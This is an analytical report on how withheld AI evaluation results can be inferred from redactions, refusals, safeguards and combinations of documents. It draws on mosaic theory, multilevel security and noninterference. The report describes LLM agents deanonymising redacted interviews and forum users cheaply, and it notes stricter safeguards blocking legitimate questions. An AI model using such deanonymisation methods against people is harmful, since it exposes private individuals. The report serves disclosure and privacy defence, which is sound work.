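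Another approach is to accept that refusals leak information and keep track of how much. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) counts each refusal as something the reader has learned when deciding whether to answer the next question. The method covers mixtures of sums, highest values, lowest values and other statistics.

In *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet (1983) compared several rules for when a question-answering system should refuse, and proved that one is safe even if the user knows which facts the system is keeping secret. For yes-or-no questions, the basic principle is to refuse whenever either answer would expose a secret, even if the true answer would not.

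### What a black box can show

A redaction can leak information in the same way as a refusal. Suppose a system card rates a model on ten hazards. Nine entries read "below threshold", and a black box covers the tenth. If the developer redacts only results above the threshold, readers know that the tenth result is above it. Covering all ten entries would prevent this, but would also hide nine harmless results. The size of the box can be a clue too, since a space that fits "Low" or "High" may be too narrow for "Critical". Readers can draw these conclusions from a single copy, without comparing differently redacted versions.

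When a developer explains a redaction, as California's law requires, the reason can also reveal information. If a developer cites "public safety" for hiding a biology result, that suggests the result contains something dangerous. Citing "trade secrets" would suggest much less. The law lets the developer be vaguer where needed for secrecy, but if it is vague only about dangerous results, readers can infer the danger from the vagueness.

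The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines allow less detailed public reports on models that have crossed a danger threshold, so an unusually sparse report can be a sign that a model has crossed one. An idea from Kenthapadi and colleagues' work on databases suggests a remedy. Developers could set the level of detail before running the test, choosing a level that would be safe for the worst possible result. Reports on harmless models would then be sparse too, which is the opposite of what some of the Forum's experts want.

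### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Governments have long used a uniform refusal to protect secrets. Americans call it a "Glomar response", after a ship that the CIA used in the 1970s to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about the CIA's efforts to stop the press from reporting on the ship, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that any existed.

Refusing to comment conceals a fact only if the publisher also refuses when there is nothing to hide. Suppose that ten out of 100 models have crossed a danger threshold, and that their developers always refuse to discuss it. If every other developer refuses too, a reader who hears a refusal still puts the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 10%. But if the developers of 80 safe models say that their models haven't crossed it, only 20 models remain, and ten of those have crossed it, so a refusal raises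 the chance to 50%.

A voluntary agreement to say nothing is fragile because developers with good results want to publish them. Each time a developer denies having bad results, those who stay silent look worse, which gives the next safe developer more reason to issue a denial. Sam Altman has already said that OpenAI took part in the confidential White House framework. If other participants did the same, readers would start to assume that the silent companies had stayed out.

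A regulator could require developers to give the same answer whatever the truth is, but the public would then lose denials as well as admissions. That loss might be acceptable for a narrow question, such as whether a particular unpatched weakness affects a particular model. It would be hard to justify when the question is whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because outsiders need that information to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

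### Safeguards and release decisions

A developer can refuse to discuss a result and still reveal it by acting on it. Many safety policies state what a company will do if a model crosses a threshold, so a reader who knows the policy can infer the result from the action.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for earlier models. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under the lower level of protection, so readers could tell which model worried the company more without seeing a score. Even without Anthropic's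 explanation, users might have guessed that something had changed when the new safeguards blocked their biology questions.

In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

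Precautions like these make the use of extra safeguards less revealing. Suppose five models out of 100 have clearly crossed a threshold and another 15 are uncertain, three of which have crossed it. If developers protected only the five clear cases, the extra safeguards would prove that a model had crossed. If they also protected the uncertain models, only eight of the 20 protected models, or 40%, would have crossed. The precaution increases safety and secrecy, but it also blocks some legitimate questions to models that never needed the safeguards.

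Releasing a model can reveal an upper limit on a withheld result. When OpenAI launched Deep Research, a research tool built on o3, in February 2025, its policy allowed it to deploy only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Anyone who trusted OpenAI to follow the policy could infer from the launch alone that the model was rated no higher than "medium". The published "medium" rating added only that the model was not rated "low".

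Restricted access can show which kind of result caused concern. If only vetted security companies can use a model's hacking abilities, outsiders can easily guess that the concern came from the hacking tests. Delays are harder to interpret, because a company may also postpone a launch if it is short of computing power or the product is unfinished.

A vague policy weakens all of these inferences. A company that promises to add safeguards "as appropriate" reveals little when it adds them, since readers do not know what result prompted the decision.

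## Can a publisher tell in advance which documents will combine to reveal a secret?

A publisher can find some of the combinations that would reveal a secret in advance, but it can't be sure of finding them all. People who declassify government records call this the mosaic problem. Each document passes review by itself, but a reader can combine it with public information to work out something the reviewers meant to protect. A mosaic is much harder to find than a leak through totals or averages, which a publisher can check with a formula, because it may consist of ordinary sentences scattered across many documents.

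### One message, released twice

*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives a real example. In 1987, William Cockell sent a classified message to Colin Powell, then a White House national security official. The government later released the message twice, with different parts blacked out. One version hides an earlier statement but shows that it led to a discussion of restructuring Egypt's military debt. The other hides the references to Egypt but leaves in a question about whether one or both of the aircraft carriers then in the Mediterranean were nuclear.

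The missing piece was a 1984 Washington Post report that Egypt had just let a nuclear-powered American navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. With all three pieces, a reader can infer that the message was probably about how debt relief might persuade Egypt to let more nuclear-powered ships through.

Software can prevent part of this leak by finding the earlier version of a document and showing the reviewer what was withheld from it. A developer that prepares several versions of a system card could do the same. A leak through the newspaper story is harder to prevent, because the reviewer would have to search everything published for facts that might reveal the secret when combined with the document.

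### Testing redactions on 4,000 secrets

Rollings and Oard tested how well software could help with that search. They used HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers usually require facts from two Wikipedia extracts. Suppose the secret is that Jack Lemmon won a best actor award. A reader could infer it after learning from one text that he was the lead actor in *The Apartment* and from another that the film won an award for best lead actor.

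The experiment worked as follows:

1. Take 4,000 questions and treat each answer as a secret.
2. Give a model ten paragraphs for each question, including two that together contain the answer. One of those two is the review set, which the publisher is thinking of releasing. The other nine are already public, so nobody can redact them.
3. If the model answers correctly, delete each sentence of the review paragraph in turn and ask again. A sentence whose removal makes the model fail becomes the proposed redaction.
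4. Make that redaction and see whether a different model can still answer.

They used two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B), a program built for this kind of question (Beam Retriever), and an older, simpler neural network. The language models' results varied with the prompt, and the table shows their results for the prompt that asked for one supporting sentence.

| Model trying to infer the secret | Secrets inferred | No single redaction stopped it | One redaction could stop it | Share of those stopped by the best choices of a different model |
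|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever | 2,722 | 2,083 | 639 | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 1,380 | 990 | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 903 | 1,032 | 44.1% |
| Older neural network | 1,697 | 1,436 | 261 | 42.5% |

Beam Retriever, the strongest model, found the answer in 2,083 cases whichever sentence was missing. The experiment did not establish why, so these cases cannot all be counted as leaks from the review paragraphs. In some, the nine public paragraphs may have been enough, or the model may have learned the answer in training, so withholding the whole review paragraph would not have helped. In others, the review paragraph may have given the crucial fact twice, so the publisher would have had to redact both sentences.

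For the other 639 secrets, deleting one sentence was enough, but the right sentence depended on the model trying to infer the secret. Deleting the sentences chosen with GPT-4o stopped Beam Retriever from inferring the secret in only 285 cases, and no other model's choices did better. Even when GPT-4o chose redactions under one prompt and tried to infer the secrets itself under another, the redactions gave only 60% of the possible protection.

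When deleting one sentence could stop GPT-4o from making an inference, the sentence GPT-4o suggested did so 54% of the time, which Rollings and Oard consider no better than random. Beam Retriever picked a suitable sentence 94% of the time. A publisher using a general language model would do better to delete sentences and test whether the model can still make the inference than to trust its account of which sentences it relied on.

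### Secrets in a network of facts

Wikipedia often repeats information, and language models are trained on it. Rollings and Oard therefore ran a second experiment on a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "Jack Lemmon acted in *The Apartment*". They chose 150 facts as secrets, put a third of the rest in the review set and treated the remainder as public. Three programs, none trained on the secrets, ranked each secret against 100 other facts that were presumably false. A program scored 1 if it ranked the secret first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

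The strongest program, Bellman-Ford, averaged 0.395. Removing the one fact that helped it most with each secret lowered the average only to 0.383. Removing one fact could make a difference for only 48 of the secrets. Of the others, all three programs could infer 21 from public facts alone, none could infer another 46, and 35 would have needed more than one redaction.

Redactions chosen with one program gave between 40% and 78% of the possible protection against another program. RuleN, the weakest program at inferring secrets, chose redactions at least as well as the others, mainly because it found something to remove for more of the secrets. The program that guesses secrets best may therefore be a poor guide to what a publisher should delete.

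When Rollings and Oard chose secrets that shared people or films, a single redaction could help protect 72 secrets instead of 48. This might help an AI developer, whose secrets often concern the same model, but the secrets in the experiment were artificial.

### What an attempt costs now

The language models in that study read ten paragraphs chosen for them. Newer agents (models that can use tools such as web search) look for missing information themselves.

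In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work, and an agent matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviews were still public a month later.

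Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an LLM agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. After they removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at $1 to $4 per profile. They argue that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues but might need hours. The success rate is probably higher than it would be for most anonymous accounts, because people who link to their real names are not trying to hide.

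*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares human experts with an agent using GPT-4o. Given the names and institutions of 30 computer scientists who had consented, the experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent found about 70 facts in just over five minutes, and 92% were correct, though it refused to investigate 30% of the people.

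Models have also improved since then. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew the right answers. They compared models on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model for its time, which may explain some of the gap. Across all 822 interviews, the best models identified about 48% of the people.

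These agents were looking for people, who often have a public profile that confirms the match. A developer's unpublished test score may not appear anywhere, so a guess about it would be harder to confirm. But an agent would still collect scattered documents and compare their details, which has become far cheaper.

### Removing the revealing phrases

Standard redaction software looks for names, places and similar identifiers. After Wen and Li ran it on the 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. A description of someone's job, a project and its dates could be enough to identify them.

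Wen and Li got better results by studying successful attacks. One model examined the agents' searches and reasoning and marked the phrases that let them identify people. Wen and Li trained a smaller model on these marks and used it to choose what to redact in interviews outside its training data. The agents' average success rate fell to 35%, compared with 62% after standard redaction and 75% with no further redaction. The new method removed more text, 2.6% of characters instead of 0.4%, so better targeting may not explain the whole improvement.

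Heavier redaction also destroys harmless information. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 essays and emails, then tested which ones survived redaction. Masking sensitive words removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite each text once removed 63.4% of the sensitive facts and kept 57.2% of the harmless ones. Rewriting twice removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts, the best result, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. A system card that lost most of its harmless facts would be of little use to anyone checking a safety claim. The test treated each text separately, so it does not show how many sensitive facts a reader could recover by combining several texts.

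### A check before releasing a system card

There appears to be no published procedure for finding mosaics in system cards. A developer could adapt Rollings and Oard's method:

1. **List the secrets.** Write each one as a question with a definite answer, such as "What did Model X score on the fourth test?" Ask separately whether the model crossed a danger threshold.
2. **Collect every earlier release.** Include old system cards, differently redacted versions, blog posts, research papers and outside evaluators' reports. To check a version meant for trusted experts, add everything those experts have already received.
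3. **Try to infer each secret, first without the draft and then with it.** Use several models, plus arithmetic and score prediction for numbers. If an attempt succeeds only with the draft, the draft has completed a mosaic.
4. **Redact and repeat.** When the attempts fail, test the new draft on a model that played no part in choosing the redactions.

In the Model X example, suppose that the average of 70 is already in a blog post and the draft system card lists the scores of 80, 75 and 65. The check recovers the fourth score by subtraction, so the developer deletes the 65. On the next round, an agent finds the 65 in a university paper and recovers the fourth score again. The developer puts the 65 back, since it is public anyway, and deletes the 75 instead. The two hidden scores now add to 280 − 80 − 65 = 135. Neither can be more than 100, so the fourth score is between 35 and 100.

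The check itself creates risks. The list of secrets is more sensitive than any single item on it, so few people should see it. Web searches can also leak information. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) found that research agents often revealed private company information through their search queries, even though each query could look harmless on its own. A developer can avoid this by downloading the public documents and running the check offline, but the check will then miss anything the developer didn't download.

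If a language model writes the public draft, it should not be given the secrets. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them to keep it out of a story. The models avoided the word in a way that other models could detect.

A refusal does not count as a pass either. When Wen and Li told agents to protect people's privacy, the average success rate fell to about 22%, but in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. So the developer needs to read the search records as well as the answers.

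Human reviewers alone would probably miss many revealing combinations of documents. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance. Professional reviewers might do better, but they would still have to remember the relevant details from years of earlier documents.

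The cost depends on how thoroughly the developer searches for sentences to redact. In an invented case with 20 secrets, five models and a draft of 400 sentences, trying each secret once with each model would take 100 attempts, or $100 to $400 at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid. Repeating this with each sentence deleted in turn would take 40,000 attempts and cost up to $160,000. Repeating it with each pair of sentences deleted would take about eight million attempts. Testing only the sentences that agents used in successful attempts would cost much less.

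### What the check will miss

A failed attempt shows only that particular models could not infer the secret from particular documents. A competitor may have its own test results, and a former contractor may remember something that was never published. Models also have different strengths. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash did better than GPT-5.1 on text with identifiers masked, but worse on text that the anonymising software had garbled. Testing with several models reduces this problem, but the developer cannot test with models that do not exist yet.

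Someone else may publish the missing piece later. In one of Li's interviews, the agent found earlier papers by what seemed to be the same research team, but the project was probably still under review. Once a paper on the project appears, the interview may become easy to match to it. Similarly, the university in the Model X example could publish its score a month after the system card comes out.

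By then, the developer cannot take the system card back. Readers may have saved copies, and language models may have learned its contents. Wen and Li found that three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web. Deleting a web page would not remove that information from copies of a model that people already have. A developer can repeat the check before each new release and withhold the next piece, but sometimes the pieces already published will be enough to reveal the secret.

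### The mosaic argument in court

The US government uses the mosaic theory to refuse requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and courts have accepted the reasoning. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes a 2010 appeals court decision, which cites the Supreme Court in CIA v. Sims for the point that a detail may seem trivial to an outsider but matter a great deal to someone who can see the whole picture.

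Few people dispute the mosaic theory's claim that separate documents can combine to reveal a secret. Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that it usually appears as an argument. Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) traces how federal agencies relied on it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The abstract, reprinted by Resource Connection (2005), calls the theory "essentially valid" but criticises agencies for applying it too broadly and in ways that nobody can disprove. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely, although precedent was against him.

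The claim is hard to disprove because almost any fact could be useful to someone who knows enough other facts. An AI developer could make it about any line in a system card. The pre-release check could partly test it. A developer that wants to withhold a harmless-looking sentence could show an independent reviewer, in confidence, an attempt to infer the secret that fails without the sentence and succeeds with it. If the developer cannot do so, the reviewer has reason to doubt the claim, though a competitor with better information might still be able to use the sentence to work out the secret.

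## What does multilevel security guarantee, and where does inference get past it?

A check before release can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none. Multilevel security aims for a proof that secrets will not reach users with too low a clearance, even if a program on the computer is written to leak them. But the proof covers only what happens inside the computer, so it does not rule out a reader working out a withheld number by subtracting one published number from another.

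### No reading up, no writing down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first results of an attempt to define computer security mathematically. The typical problem was a military computer that held files of several classifications and served users with different clearances. Their model has two main rules, which Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates in simpler notation:

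- No reading up: a user may read a file only if clearance(user) ≥ label(file).
- No writing down: a user may write to a file only if label(file) ≥ current level(user).

A user's current level is the level they choose to work at, which can be anything up to their clearance. While working below their clearance, ordinary users can't read files above their current level.

Suppose a developer stores its test results under three labels, which in rising order are public, expert and regulator. A trusted expert can read public and expert files but not regulator files. An employee working at the regulator level, with Model X's fourth score on the screen, cannot save anything to a public or expert file. Writing to a higher level is allowed, so an outside researcher could add a weakness to a regulator file without being able to read the rest of it.

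The rule against writing down is needed even if everyone with a clearance is trustworthy, because their software may not be. A malicious program could use an employee's clearance to read a secret file and then copy it into a public one. An AI agent that can read test results and edit the company's website raises the same concern.

The two rules also stop an honest employee from writing a system card that reports restricted results. She can read the results if she works at the regulator level, but then she cannot write to a public file, and if she works at the public level to write the card, she cannot open the results. Bell and LaPadula solved this by exempting "trusted subjects" from the rule against writing down. Writing such a card requires a similar exemption.

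Even without an exemption, a person can carry information to a lower level by remembering it. Jajodia and Sandhu (1994) accept this risk in *Solutions to the Polyinstantiation Problem*, a report on databases that keep several records under one name for different clearances. They let someone with a secret clearance log in at the unclassified level and delete a value, trusting that person not to use the deletion as a signal.

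### Labels that neither outrank nor include each other

Three tiers in rising order are easy to manage, but many audiences can't be ranked in a single order. In a military example from Bellovin (2005), one label covers top-secret information about submarines and another covers top-secret information about planes, and neither label is higher than the other.

Denning (1976) gave such labels a general structure in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, the lowest label at least as high as both. If medical records carry the label {medical} and bank records carry {financial}, a file that combines them carries {medical, financial}, and only someone cleared for both categories can read it.

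The EU's documentation form needs labels like these because national authorities and downstream providers each receive items that the other does not. The form itself has no lattice, but an invented one with two categories, "oversight" and "integration", would fit four pieces of information as follows:

| Information | Categories in its label | National authority, cleared for oversight | Downstream provider, cleared for integration |
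|---|---|---|---|
| Range for the number of parameters | None | Can read | Can read |
| Range for the training time | Oversight | Can read | Cannot read |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Integration | Cannot read | Can read |
| A report based on both training time and hardware | Oversight and integration | Cannot read | Cannot read |

If a developer ranked these readers on a single scale, either the regulator would rank higher and automatically receive the hardware details, or the provider would rank higher and receive the training time.

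Denning's lattice also determines the label of anything calculated from labelled data. Whatever the calculation, the result gets the join of all the inputs' labels. The average of Model X's four scores gets the regulator label because one of the scores has it. An average of 10,000 scores would also get that label if only one score had it, even though the average would reveal almost nothing about that score. The rule is safe but crude, because the label doesn't depend on how much the result reveals about the secret input.

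Multilevel security catches some leaks that a simpler rule would miss. Suppose a publishing program contains the instruction "if the hazard score is above 50, remove the model's name". The program doesn't copy the score into the report, but anyone who knows the instruction can tell from the name's presence or absence whether the score was above 50. Denning calls this an implicit flow. The report must carry a label at least as high as the score's, whether or not the program removes the name.

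Changing a label can leak information too. If software moves a public file to the regulator tier whenever it contains a bad result, public readers will notice that the file has disappeared.

### Why a lattice cannot stop aggregation

The lattice is unsuitable for controlling combinations of documents, because a reader who may receive information labeled A and information labeled B may also receive anything labeled with the join of A and B. Permission to read two documents separately therefore includes permission to read them together.

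Therefore, if an intelligence agency leaves every entry in its telephone book unclassified, joins cannot make the whole book classified, because the join of a thousand unclassified labels is still unclassified. The agency could label the book secret anyway, but anyone could rebuild it from the entries.

Model X has the same problem. The average and three of the scores are public, so under the lattice the 60 that a reader calculates from them is public too, even though the same 60 has the highest label in the regulator's file. Bell and LaPadula recognised this limitation. In a passage that Rushby quotes, they write that their model "anticipates protection of information containers rather than of the information itself".

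### Noninterference

The Bell–LaPadula rules specify which operations a computer should refuse but don't define what it means for a secret to stay secret, a criticism made in the Purdue University lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*. The gap matters because a program can send a signal without writing to a file, for example by slowing the computer down whenever a secret number is high.

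*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined secrecy by what users can observe. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

To write this as a formula, let w be any sequence of actions by all the users of a system. Delete every action by members of group G and call the shorter sequence p(w). Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the sequence w. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

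out(u, w) = out(u, p(w))

for every possible sequence w and every user u in G′. The formula has to hold for all sequences, so a system fails if even one unusual series of commands would let something through.

In tiered disclosure, G would be everyone cleared above the public level, and G′ would be the public. The public website would have to look exactly as it would if the evaluators had never logged in. Goguen and Meseguer call a group like the evaluators "invisible" because its members can see others without being seen.

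The original definition protects only what high-level users put into a system, but a system can also produce a secret from inputs that are not secret. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* gives the example of a program that generates encryption keys. A hazard test can do the same. If an ordinary user starts an automatic test of a downloadable model on public questions, the inputs are all public, but the score may need the regulator label. A program that copied the score to the website would still satisfy the definition, because there are no high-level actions to delete.

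A developer can close this gap by treating the score as a secret input to the program that prepares the website. The public material stays fixed while the score varies, and the page must never change:

page(public material, score of 40) = page(public material, score of 60).

### Nondeducibility

David Sutherland proposed a weaker condition in 1986. Under nondeducibility, a public observation must never let anyone rule out a possible value of the secret. As McLean states it, if H is a possible set of secret values and L is a possible set of public ones, then

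P(H) > 0 and P(L) > 0 together imply P(H | L) > 0.

Purdue University's lecture notes *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* explain the idea with possible worlds. Each world is one way the system could have run. A reader who sees a public value can rule out the worlds in which that value would have been different. If none of the remaining worlds has a score of 60, the reader has learned that the score is not 60, and the system fails.

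Publishing Model X's rounded average would break this condition because it eliminates every score except 58, 59, 60 and 61. But nondeducibility allows a release that makes one answer almost certain, provided that the others stay possible. Suppose readers give a 25% chance that a model crossed a danger threshold, and the developer publishes a yes-or-no answer that is deliberately wrong 1% of the time. After a "yes", the chance is

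(0.25 × 0.99) ÷ (0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 97%.

A reader cannot rule out that the model stayed below the threshold, so the answer passes, but few people would say the developer had kept the secret.

McLean also objects that nondeducibility is symmetric, so if seeing L cannot rule out H, seeing H cannot rule out L. Applied to all the data in a system, nondeducibility would prohibit a regulator from keeping a log of what public users do, even though information may normally flow upwards. Sutherland's definition avoids this by protecting only high-level users' inputs, which leaves the same gap for secret test scores as the original version of noninterference.

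McLean considers a stricter condition that accounts for probability and time. It requires that the secret history not change the probability of what the public sees next, given everything the public has already seen. The answer that is wrong 1% of the time would fail this condition because a "yes" is 99 times as likely if the model crossed the threshold as if it did not.

### A public summary has to break the rule

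A useful summary of a secret evaluation cannot satisfy noninterference. Suppose a system card reads "above the danger threshold" if Model X's score is 60 and "below the danger threshold" if it is 40. The public text then depends on secret data, which noninterference forbids. A card could satisfy noninterference only if its text were the same for every possible result. It could describe test methods that the evaluators had settled in advance, but not how the model did.

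Readers want a system card because its text depends on the evaluation results. Tiered disclosure therefore requires declassification, the deliberate, authorised release of information from a higher level to a lower one. The developer must decide how much to release and who can release it.

A trusted subject, meaning a person or program exempt from the rule against writing down, is a poor way to control this because the exemption covers anything the subject writes. Goguen and Meseguer thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to give part of a system such freedom. They preferred to name the commands through which one group may affect another and prove that no other command has any effect. A developer could create one command, "publish risk rating", and require that nothing evaluators do with other commands affects what the public sees. The command would have to accept only a rating from a fixed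 list, because someone could use a free-text field to publish a whole transcript.

Control over labels matters as much as control over publication. McLean (1987) showed this with an imaginary computer called System Z. When anyone asks for access to a file, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest level and grants the request. Everyone can then read everything, yet the system never breaks the Bell–LaPadula rules, because nobody is reading up or writing down when everything has the same label. To prevent this, Goguen and Meseguer show how to state a policy under which only a designated security officer can change permissions.

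The computer scientists Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands later sorted declassification rules according to what may be released, who may release it, where in the system, and when. For a system card, a complete rule might let a named review board publish one of four risk ratings, through one program, after the model's safeguards are in place. It should also stop outsiders from influencing what is released, as they can when a website lets them choose which models' results are averaged.

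### Measuring the release in bits

Entropy measures how much a declassification reveals. Suppose again that readers give a 25% chance that a model crossed a threshold. Their uncertainty is

−0.25 × log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits.

A truthful yes or no removes all of the uncertainty, so it releases 0.81 bits on average. A "yes" has a 25% probability and conveys log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 bits, while a "no" conveys about 0.42. If the answer is deliberately wrong 1% of the time, it still releases about 0.74 bits on average, so the errors conceal very little.

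A developer can also limit how much a release reveals without knowing what readers believe. If a release has m possible versions, it can reveal at most log₂ m bits about all the secret data combined. A rating on a four-level scale reveals at most 2 bits, and separate ratings for ten hazards reveal at most 20, even if the evaluators hold thousands of pages of transcripts. The limit applies only if everything else about the release stays fixed. If the developer can choose any of eight publication dates, the date can reveal another 3 bits.

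A disclosure that leaks little on average can still reveal the one fact that mattered. Suppose readers think there is only a 1% chance that a model crossed the threshold. A truthful answer releases just 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always an unsurprising "no". But a "yes" takes readers from 1% to certainty and conveys 6.6 bits. A developer that approved every release averaging below 0.1 bits would approve this one, although it would fully expose the secret in the only case where there was something alarming to hide.

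Bits also don't measure importance. The last digit of a score on a harmless test conveys 3.3 bits if all ten digits are equally likely. That is about 40 times the average for the threshold answer, even though the digit needs no protection.

Measuring a reader's uncertainty after only one particular release can be even more misleading. In the earlier example of a company that stopped reporting its biology test, the chance of a bad result rose from 10% to 53%. The reader's uncertainty also rose, from 0.47 bits to almost 1 bit, because 53% is close to a coin toss. A developer that applied Denning's entropy test to that outcome alone would find no disclosure, even though a bad result had become five times as likely. Uncertainty can rise in a particular case like this one, although it cannot rise on average over everything the company might do.

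A developer should therefore calculate the average and also check the worst case, by estimating how much each possible version of the release would change readers' beliefs about each secret. If a "yes" would reveal too much, the developer can replace the question with a less precise one or decide that the public ought to know the answer. A high number of bits doesn't settle that choice, because there may be good reasons to release all of them when a model has crossed a danger threshold.

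### Outside knowledge, correlations and shared notes

Even a perfectly controlled declassification can reveal more than the developer intended, because the security models describe only the system. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not deal with inferences from authorised information, whether logical or statistical. They also assume that users may learn things in other ways, which they do not try to describe. The university laboratory that tested Model X itself and got 65 did not use the developer's computer, so no rule about that computer could cover its score.

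Text that satisfies noninterference can also help readers infer a withheld fact. Readers need to know that all four tests count equally to work out Model X's missing score. If the developer wrote that statement before testing began, it satisfies noninterference, because no result could have affected it.

Noninterference also doesn't stop readers from inferring secrets through correlations in the world. In an earlier example, a high public score on one test left readers over 99% sure that Model X had crossed the hazard threshold. Publishing that score would not violate noninterference, because changing the hazard score in the secret file would not change the public score.

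McLean argues that this is the right verdict for a computer. Suppose a system records each change to a public file in a secret log before making the change. Anyone who knew the log could predict the public file perfectly, but no secret has leaked, because the log entry and the change both come from the same public command. He concludes that a breach occurs only if the secret value influenced the public one as well as being correlated with it.

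The two test scores also share a cause, general capability. The scores are therefore correlated, and a reader can use the public score to guess the hazard score even if the hazard score did not influence the public one. A developer that relied on McLean's test would approve the publication even though it leaks the hazard score.

Noninterference protects against readers who share what they know, as long as nothing has been declassified. If no public user's view depends on the secret, combining all their views reveals nothing about it. The protection ends once different readers receive different authorised pieces of information. Suppose everyone knows that exactly one of Models X and Y has crossed a threshold. One auditor receives an anonymised table showing that System 1 crossed it and System 2 did not. Another receives only the key, which says that System 1 is Model X. Each auditor alone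 still puts the chance that Model X crossed at 50%, and so has learned zero bits about which model did. If they share what they have, they learn that it was Model X, which is one bit of information.

A developer that measured each auditor's release separately and added the results would get zero. If neither auditor's label outranks the other's, the computer can stop the auditors from opening each other's files but not from talking on the phone. To measure this risk, the developer has to calculate what the two would know if they shared everything.

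### What these models were built to do

The models' designers were trying to stop software from leaking data and did not claim to judge what an authorised statement would mean to a reader, so it would be unfair to call these gaps failures. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, describe a method that a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the computer, could use to check before the program runs that its supposedly nonconfidential results cannot depend on confidential input.

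Checking a program in advance avoids a leak that can occur when the computer blocks forbidden operations as they happen. Denning points out that a dishonest program could deliberately attempt such operations, and someone could read the secret from the record of which ones the computer blocked.

Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages in making a system secure: finding out what a community needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets them. Only the proof is purely mathematical. The first stage includes deciding what readers should be able to learn, such as whether the public should know that Model X's hacking risk is "high". A proof cannot correct a bad decision made at that stage.

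The guarantee remains useful to an AI developer. If the program that builds the public website can provably receive test results only through the approved ratings, reviewers don't have to worry that it has hidden a score in the page's code or changed a paragraph in response to one. They still have to check the finished page against everything already public.

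## How have multilevel databases tried to close inference channels?

Security labels control who can read each row of a database, but users can still learn about hidden rows from how the database handles ordinary requests. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, researchers developed several ways to prevent this. None was designed for AI evaluations, so this section applies them by analogy to an invented table of test results, in which a hacking score above 50 counts as dangerous.

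| Label | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Model X | Coding | 80 |
| Public | Model X | Science | 75 |
| Public | Model X | Mathematics | 65 |
| Regulator | Model X | Hacking | 60 |
| Public | Model Y | Hacking | 35 |

The regulator can see all five rows, and everyone else can see four.

### Keeping two versions of a row

A database normally allows only one row for each thing it describes, which here means one row for each combination of model and test. Suppose an employee working at the public level tries to add a hacking score of 45 for Model X, which a university has reported. The employee can't see the regulator's row. The database could respond in three ways:

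- It could reject the entry because a row already exists, which would tell the employee that there is a hidden hacking result.
- It could replace the 60 with 45, which would keep the secret but destroy the regulator's data.
- It could keep both rows, so that public users see 45 and the regulator sees both scores.

Keeping several records under one name, one for each clearance level, is called polyinstantiation. It also helps when the public row comes first. If the table already contains the 45 and an evaluator at the regulator level tries to enter 60, the database can't put the secret score in the public row. It also can't relabel that row "regulator", because public users would notice that the row had disappeared. It has to either keep both rows or stop the evaluator from recording a genuine result.

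Polyinstantiation hides the secret from public users but can confuse the people who are allowed to see it. A companion volume to Ashby and colleagues' survey, also from 1996, describes several ways that duplicates can arise. The regulator can't tell from the table whether the 45 is a deliberate lie, an independent result, an entry someone made at the wrong level, or an old score someone was about to delete.

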